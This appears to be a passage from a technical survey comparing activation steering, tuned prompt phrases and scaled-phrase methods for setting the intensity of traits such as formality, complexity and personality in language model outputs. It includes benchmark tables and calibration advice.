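*Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) reports an approximately linear response for formality and for conceptual complexity, meaning how advanced an explanation is. The evidence is plots of scores from GPT-4.1 for α between about −40 and 40, with text quality falling at the extremes. The paper doesn't measure how straight the lines are or test whether a line fitted to a few settings predicts the others. The middle of an S-curve also looks fairly straight, so the plots do not contradict the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

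To get their vector, they fine-tune one small set of extra weights on formal texts and another on informal texts, then run the model on the same text with and without the extra weights. Subtracting the two activations cancels out the content, so the formal and informal training texts can be about different subjects. To reduce noise, they keep only the eight directions along which these differences vary most. They then take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Outliers affect it less than they affect the average.

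On Qwen2.5-7B, steering gave a mean formality of 8.6 in the formal direction and 2.2 in the informal direction. A vector built by subtracting averages gave 6.8 and 2.3, so the more involved method helped mainly in the formal direction. For complexity, the gain was small, with means of 8.4 and 2.8 compared with 8.0 and 2.9.

In tests that changed one part of the method at a time, using only the last token instead of averaging over all tokens cut the highest complexity score from 8.4 to 4.3. Replacing the geometric median with an ordinary average cut it only to 8.2.

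When Wang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards simple explanations, complexity fell to 1.9, but scientific accuracy was only 4.1 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for complex explanations. A slider labelled "simpler" could therefore also make answers less correct.

Three annotators compared the outputs of three methods for 50 questions and chose the best and the worst. They picked *Causal-Steer* as best 65% of the time for complex answers and 59% for simple ones. The test covered only these two ends of the scale, so it provides no evidence that people perceive the levels between them as evenly spaced.

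### Setting several traits at once

Wang and colleagues also steered formality and complexity together by adding both vectors with separate coefficients. Both scores changed smoothly, but raising either coefficient tended to raise both, so a user who asks for a more advanced explanation will also get a more formal one. This is natural, since technical writing is usually formal, but it means the calibration for one slider changes when the user moves the other.

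The angle between two vectors explains part of this. Suppose the vectors for formality and complexity have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Adding 10 units of the formality vector moves the activation 10 units towards formality and 6 towards complexity. To get the same 10 units of formality without changing complexity, the program has to add 15.6 units of the formality vector and subtract 9.4 units of the complexity vector. The combined vector has length 12.5, a quarter longer than the original push, so removing the side effect leaves less of the usable range for raising formality.

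Steering with one trait's vector can affect a related trait in the text less than the similarity between their vectors suggests. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" correlate at 0.60, but steering with only the "nervous" vector increased carelessness just 18% as much as it increased nervousness.

Findings differ on how far trait vectors can simply be added. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study that found addition works when the vectors are nearly perpendicular, and another that found the directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another. The paper's own method extracts a single vector for the desired combination of traits, so no addition is needed. That may suit a fixed persona, but it doesn't allow the strength of each trait to be adjusted separately.

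#### Training each vector to expect the others

Even perpendicular vectors can interfere if the program adds them at different layers. The first vector changes the activations that reach later layers, so the second acts on activations unlike those it was built from. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* addresses this by building the vectors in sequence. The first comes from a classifier trained to separate high from low levels of one trait. The classifier for the second trait trains on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the first vector at random strengths, so it has to find a direction that works at any of those strengths. This also makes the vectors more nearly perpendicular.

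In the test, the target profile for Llama-3-8B was high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the model's short answers to a personality questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | high | high | low | low |
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors built separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
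| Vectors built in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separate vectors nearly tripled perplexity and hardly changed the personality. The vectors built in sequence changed all three traits substantially but raised perplexity by 46%, close to the study's limit of 50%. Some answers also show signs of obsession. The steered model's response to a statement about having few artistic interests began "I'm a total diva".

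The study calibrates only the ends of each slider. The top is the coefficient that produces the strongest trait while keeping perplexity within the limit and lowering a measure of text quality by less than 25%. The bottom is the smallest coefficient with a statistically clear effect. The three-trait test covered only extremes, so it doesn't show whether a user could request someone slightly extraverted and very anxious.

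#### Less room for each trait

The slider study lists as a limitation of its method that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active. Simple geometry predicts this even if the traits don't interfere with each other. Suppose the text stays coherent as long as the total push is at most 20 units. One trait can use all 20. The sum of k perpendicular pushes of equal size is √k times as long as each push, so two traits get 14.1 units each and four get 10 each. If the vectors point in similar directions, each trait gets even less.

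Subbiah and colleagues tested up to four vectors at once and compared four ways to combine them. One method made the vectors perpendicular before adding them, another applied each at a different layer, and two averaged them. Averaging weakens each trait because, with four vectors, each is applied at a quarter of its strength. But all four methods lost a good deal of trait strength as the number of vectors grew, and none avoided the trade-off between trait strength and coherence. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the settings need to be retuned for each combination.

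For graded control of several traits, the number of combinations to measure grows quickly. With five settings per trait, a full sweep needs five measurements for one trait, 25 for two and 625 for four. Pre-Control avoids this sweep because its value function predicts every score from the current activation, but its low success rates show how hard it is to hit several targets at once. A designer who needs several sliders could calibrate each trait alone, then test a few combinations that users are likely to choose, and narrow the sliders' ranges wherever coherence falls too low.

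## Words and coefficients compared on the same tasks

Jin and colleagues calibrated only coefficients and Tabach tested only phrases, so neither study shows which control works better. A fair comparison tests both controls on the same models, traits and targets, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2024. Their models are now old, but most later studies use fewer intensity levels or test only one of the two controls.

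### Ten levels of five traits

The five traits were anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, with 300 queries for each. The model had to answer each query at ten levels of the trait. One control method put a phrase for each level in the prompt. The other was representation engineering, an early form of activation steering that finds a trait's direction from the model's activations on prompts meant to evoke that trait.

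Both controls got the same tuning. Zhou and colleagues began with more settings than they needed, such as 20 phrases for anger running from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger". They tried the candidates on held-out questions and kept the sequence of ten with the lowest value of

(error + spread) ÷ (target range × relevance)

Error is the average distance from the target, and spread is the variation between queries. Dividing by relevance penalises settings that make the model ignore the question.

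Three models, Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, went through both tests. These are their average results:

| Trait | Error, phrases | Error, coefficient | Spread, phrases | Spread, coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.74 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Happiness | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.06 | 2.05 |
| Formality | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Understandability | 2.29 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.95 |
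| Conciseness | 1.24 | 1.35 | 3.30 | 0.86 |

Prompting had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and trait. The steering coefficient had the lower error on understandability with Mistral and Llama 2 13B and, by a narrow margin, on conciseness with Mistral.

The errors are far too small to be in Elo points and are presumably in levels. If so, always producing the middle of the scale, whatever level was requested, would give an error of 2.5. Most of the errors are well below that, but still about a level or more out of ten. On Mistral, the phrases for understandability had an error of 3.70, which is worse than always producing the middle of the scale.

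The coefficient's one clear advantage was that its answers varied much less in length at a given setting. Its answers were also about as relevant, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.86 for phrases. But the judge rated relevance only as yes or no, and the study did not score fluency, so a clumsy answer on the right subject got full credit. Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompting is about as good as representation engineering or slightly better.

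#### How much the choice of phrase matters

That result is for tuned phrases. Zhou and colleagues also tested a fixed list of ten phrases, the same for every trait. They made the list by asking GPT-4 for common adverbs of degree and keeping the most frequent. It ran from "extremely not" through "a little bit not" and "a little bit" to "extremely". In a third test, each model used phrases selected on all the other models. The table shows the average error over the five traits.

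| Model | Phrases tuned for it | Phrases tuned on other models | Fixed adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 1.46 | 2.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.96 | 1.51 | 2.30 |

The fixed adverbs did worse than the tuned phrases on all five traits in both models. Much of GPT-4's average error of 2.74 with the fixed adverbs comes from conciseness, where the error was 7.17. Without conciseness, the average is still 1.63, compared with 0.60 for tuned phrases. The experiment does not separate the effect of tuning from the effect of a better list, because the tuned phrases came from lists with more vivid wording, while the fixed adverbs produced odd English such as "extremely not formal".

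The phrase needed to produce a given level also varied by model. To write at level 3 of formality, GPT-4 needed "highly inappropriate", while Llama 2 70B needed "neutral". Sometimes even the order of the phrases differed between two models. Using one model's phrases with another raised the error in 26 of 30 cases.

On both of the smaller Llama models, phrases tuned on other models still had a lower average error (1.16 and 1.18) than coefficients tuned on the model itself (1.72 and 1.37). On Mistral, the coefficient had the lower error, at 1.66 compared with 1.92. A scale of phrases tuned on another model may therefore be a reasonable starting point, but it needs testing before use.

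### Scaling the effect of a phrase

Words come in steps, and even a well-tuned list has gaps between its phrases. Zhang and colleagues, in *From Words to Widgets*, found a way to turn a phrase into a continuous control. Their program runs the model twice for each new token, once with the phrase in the prompt and once without, and measures the difference:

F(x) = log p(x, with the phrase) − log p(x, without it)

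F is positive for tokens that the phrase makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The program then multiplies F by a number λ and adds it to the log-probability without the phrase:

log p_λ(x) = log p(x, without the phrase) + λF(x)

Finally, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the result is the same as with the ordinary prompt. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the phrase's effect, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

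Suppose an email can open only with "Dear" or "Hey", and that adding "in a formal tone" raises the probability of "Dear" from 20% to 40%. The phrase doubles the probability of "Dear" and multiplies that of "Hey" by 0.75. At λ = 2 the program applies both changes twice, which gives 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 for "Dear" and 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.45 for "Hey". After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the probability of "Dear" is 64%. It would be 29% at λ = 0.5 and 83% at λ = 3.

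The arithmetic is the same as in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, with F in place of M. The probability of a mildly formal word can therefore rise and then fall as λ grows. But M is a fixed average over many contexts, whereas the program recalculates F at every token. Where the phrase would make no difference, F is close to zero, and the push is too. This method is not activation steering, because it does not change the activations.

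To apply several sliders at once, the method adds their λF terms. It requires extra computation because each token takes two more passes through the model than there are sliders, so three sliders take five passes, though running them as a batch reduces the delay. It also needs the probability of every possible next token, so Zhang and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-8B.

#### Tests of the scaled phrase

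One study compared scaling a phrase with putting a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", on 100 writing requests and 35 style traits. Each request asked for one, two or three traits at levels from 1 to 7, and a judge scored the results on the same scale. The study included no adverbs, so it did not test whether scaling a phrase works better than "slightly" or "very".

On average, each extra level requested raised the judge's score by 0.61 with the scaled phrase and by 0.32 with the number. A separate analysis that pools all the scores gives similar slopes, and also shows how they change with the number of traits:

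| Traits controlled at once | Slope, scaled phrase | Slope, number in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Five traits (agreeable, friendly, generous, warm and active) responded no better to the scaled phrase than to the number. Most of these are forms of niceness, and chat models tend to be nice by default. That might explain why the highest settings added little, but it doesn't explain why the lowest settings did not make the text less nice.

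The slope also depends on how the researchers match λ to the seven levels. They spaced the levels evenly from −10 to 10, at −10, −6.7, −3.3, 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. The effect grew until about λ = 3.3 and then levelled off, but 3.3 is the first setting above zero, so saturation could have begun anywhere below it. The finished slider runs from 0 to 3, which falls between two neighbouring settings in this test, so we can learn little from the slopes about how evenly the slider responds. The researchers also did not score the coherence of the text, although a λ as extreme as 10 could easily damage it.

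Zhang and colleagues then had 12 people use the sliders and an ordinary chat interface with the same model. They had to reproduce given versions of an email or an explanation by prompting, without editing the text. Each version had four required properties, such as a formal tone or a client as the reader. Participants met an average of 3.61 of the four with the sliders and 3.31 with chat. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the sliders and 4.08 with chat.

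The difference in results is modest, and the scaling formula may not account for all of it. The interface also had drop-down menus and on-off switches, suggested preferences, highlighted each control's effect and kept a history of drafts. The scoring recorded only whether each property was present, so it did not test fine control. Still, participants' comments show why people want fine control. One had asked the chat model to cut a text to about half, got a fifth, and could only try to lengthen it again by adding degree adverbs to the request. Another tried each slider's maximum first, because the middle settings meant little to someone who didn't know where the scale ended.

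### What one direction cannot copy

According to *Steer Like the LLM*, a steering vector with a fixed coefficient could reproduce a prompt's effect exactly if the prompt moved every activation in the same direction and by the same distance at every token.

The second condition fails, as the uneven effect of the sycophancy instruction showed. The first also fails for some instructions. When the researchers trained a controller with one direction per layer to imitate the effect of formatting instructions, the match hardly improved for several of them. Some of these instructions contain a number, as in "Include two sections", and a single vector for "sections" cannot represent whether the user wants two or three.

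*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests control at three "granularities", which refer to how specific a request is, not to intensity. For example, a request at the broadest level is to be more enthusiastic, one at the middle level is to show enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and one at the most specific level is to use the word "hooray".

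The benchmark has 72 such targets, covering personality, sentiment and language. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for expressing the target, following the instruction and fluency, and the three scores were combined into a harmonic mean. The steering strength for each target came from a search on separate validation questions. These are the average results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Control | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
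|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Vector from subtracting averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched a plain prompt on broad aims but did much worse on exact wording. Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern, although adding three examples to the prompt made prompting better on broad aims too. Formality and warmth are broad aims, which steering handles best. If an email needs to be slightly formal and open with "Dear Dr Okafor", the prompt is the better way to set the opening.

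The main test used only one chosen strength for each target, so the benchmark shows whether a control can produce a trait at all, but not whether it can produce a specified amount of it.

### Using both at once

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared steering, prompting and the two together on a practical task, writing summaries. Thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The traits were sentiment, readability, toxicity and focus on a given topic. Steering vectors came from 100 pairs of texts, and the coefficients ran from −5 to 5. The prompts either encouraged the trait, discouraged it or didn't mention it.

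The table shows results for news summaries written by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. Higher sentiment scores mean more positive text, and higher difficulty scores mean more complex language. For readability, a positive coefficient and an encouraging prompt are both meant to make the text simpler.

| Control | Sentiment | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| α = −2 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
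| α = −1 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| Discouraging prompt | −0.30 | 7.19 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| α = 1 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| α = 2 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

A steering coefficient of 1 in either direction changed sentiment about as much as a prompt did, and a coefficient of 2 changed it much more. The prompt was better than steering at making the text more complex. A coefficient of 2 simplified the text less than a coefficient of 1 did, and the spread of difficulty scores was twice as large, so the summaries were becoming erratic.

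In larger models, steering and prompting were about equally strong. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but steering coefficients above 2 or below -2 damaged it badly. Before the text collapsed into repeated words, steering led the models to invent facts that suited the trait. For example, summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes reported good news that was not in the article. Steering for readability was less prone to this, presumably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what it says.

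Combining a prompt with steering gave the strongest control over every trait. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to 0.5, but adding an encouraging prompt reduced the required coefficient to 0.5. The advantage shrank at larger coefficients, and at the same coefficient the combination could damage a summary more than steering alone. The combination works best for getting the same intensity from a smaller coefficient.

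*Steer Like the LLM* found a similar gain on formatting instructions. The percentages show how often the model followed the instructions, with coherence scores in brackets.

| Model | Instruction in the prompt | Constant vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% (81.5) | 19.0% (89.2) | 77.6% (77.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% (94.8) | 13.4% (96.7) | 91.5% (94.3) |

On Gemma, the vector alone did almost nothing, since the model met 11.4% of the requirements with no instruction or steering. Adding it to the instruction removed about two fifths of the remaining failures. One explanation is that an instruction shifts the S-curve, as example answers did in tests by Bigelow and colleagues. The model then starts on a steeper part of the curve, where a small amount of steering has more effect.

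Neither study tested a scale of intensity words alongside the coefficients. In the summaries, steering had ten nonzero settings and prompting had only two besides neutral, so a more forceful prompt might have narrowed the gap. Some of the sentiment scores also came from a word list, which can give a text a higher score for repeating positive words.

### Why the results conflict

Zhou and colleagues found that prompting was more accurate than steering, while Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger in small models. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark built from sparse autoencoder features, found that prompting outperformed every other method it tested. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different versions of each method and measure different things.

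Activation steering methods vary widely in quality. On the smaller of two Gemma models in *AxBench*, a prompt scored 0.73 out of 2 and a vector made by subtracting average activations scored 0.18. The best controller from *Steer Like the LLM*, which adjusts its steering strength at every token in every layer, scored 0.87 on the same test, though its answers were noticeably less relevant than the prompted ones. On the larger model, the prompt scored 1.08, the subtracted vector 0.32 and the controller 1.12. A similar gap between the steering methods appeared on persona traits in Llama 3.1 8B. When coherence was matched to that of prompting, the prompt scored 95.7, the subtracted vector 30.2 and the best controller 96.4.

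Prompts vary just as much. In Zhou's study, tuning the phrases cut GPT-4's error from 2.74 to 0.63, whereas Zhang and colleagues' baseline used a number with no description of its levels. A researcher who spends a month on one method and an afternoon on the other will probably find that the first works better.

Stronger models also make better use of words. *Beyond Steering*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, reported that simple prompts were promising for controlling one trait but much worse for two. Despite its title, the results it reports are for prompting. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, describe what appears to be the same work in full. They asked three models for five levels of a trait, had GPT-4.1 compare the five texts in pairs, and calculated the rank correlation separately for each prompt. These are the averages for humour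 in stories:

| Model | Humour alone | With a fixed level of persuasiveness | With a random level of persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With five levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so Gemma and Qwen usually made at most one such swap per set when they controlled humour alone. Adding a second trait ruined Llama's control but hardly affected Qwen's, although the models are similar in size. A comparison run only on Llama would have made intensity words look much less effective.

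The choice of trait can reverse a result even within one model. Labroo and colleagues found that when Qwen wrote arguments, its correlation was only 0.65 for clarity, compared with 0.92 for humour. Llama's correlation for clarity was −0.02, so its five levels were in no consistent order. Bas and Novak found steering slightly ahead of prompting on personality traits but far behind on public figures, so a study of warmth and a study of Marie Curie impressions could reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

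Testing a wide range of settings favours steering if the study reports only how far the trait moved, because a coefficient can always go higher, while a prompt has no setting above "extremely". The result depends just as much on whether the study scores anything besides the trait. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, Gemma scored 3.02 for expressing broad aims with the subtracted vector and 2.66 with a prompt. Scoring the same texts for instruction following and fluency as well nearly closed the gap, with 3.00 for the vector and 2.96 for the prompt.

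### Choosing a control

In many cases, the choice of method depends on access to the model. An ordinary text interface allows only words or numbers in the prompt, while people who run an open model on their own machines can also scale a phrase or add a steering vector.

The choice also depends on how many levels the user needs. For up to about five, a tested list of phrases is simplest, and evidence suggests that newer models can usually keep five levels of one trait in order. Adding more phrases may not add more levels, since Tabach's ten adverbs covered only five amounts. For a continuous slider, a coefficient or a scaled phrase is a better fit. With a scaled phrase, users can type a new trait and get a slider for it at once, without collecting examples to build a vector.

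A designer who needs a specific score has to calibrate whichever control they choose. This is easier with a coefficient, because it can take any value between two measured settings. But answers will still vary after calibration. When a single email has to score close to 60, it may be more effective to generate several drafts, score each with a judge and keep the closest. This works with any control, including a phrase sent through an ordinary interface.

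More damage is acceptable in a playful story, where an odd sentence does little harm, than in a summary of a medical report, which must not contain invented facts. For factual work, the prompt should be the main way to control the trait, and any steering coefficient should stay small. Tests should also compare the output with the source, because a coherence score does not detect false statements that are fluent.

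A combination suits someone who has access to the activations and finds that the phrases are too far apart. The phrase sets the approximate level, and a small coefficient adjusts it. Suppose a user requests a formality of 65. In the earlier invented sweep, steering alone would need α ≈ 2.7, where coherence is about 78. With "a bit formal" in the prompt, suppose the emails score 50, 58 and 67 at α = −1, 0 and 1, with coherence above 90 throughout. The setting for 65 is then

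(65 − 58) ÷ (67 − 58) ≈ 0.78

The designer has to measure these three points with the phrase already in the prompt. A coefficient calibrated without it would overshoot, because the phrase raises the starting level. Each phrase on the scale needs its own short calibration, and neighbouring calibrations should overlap so that the slider does not jump when the program switches phrases.
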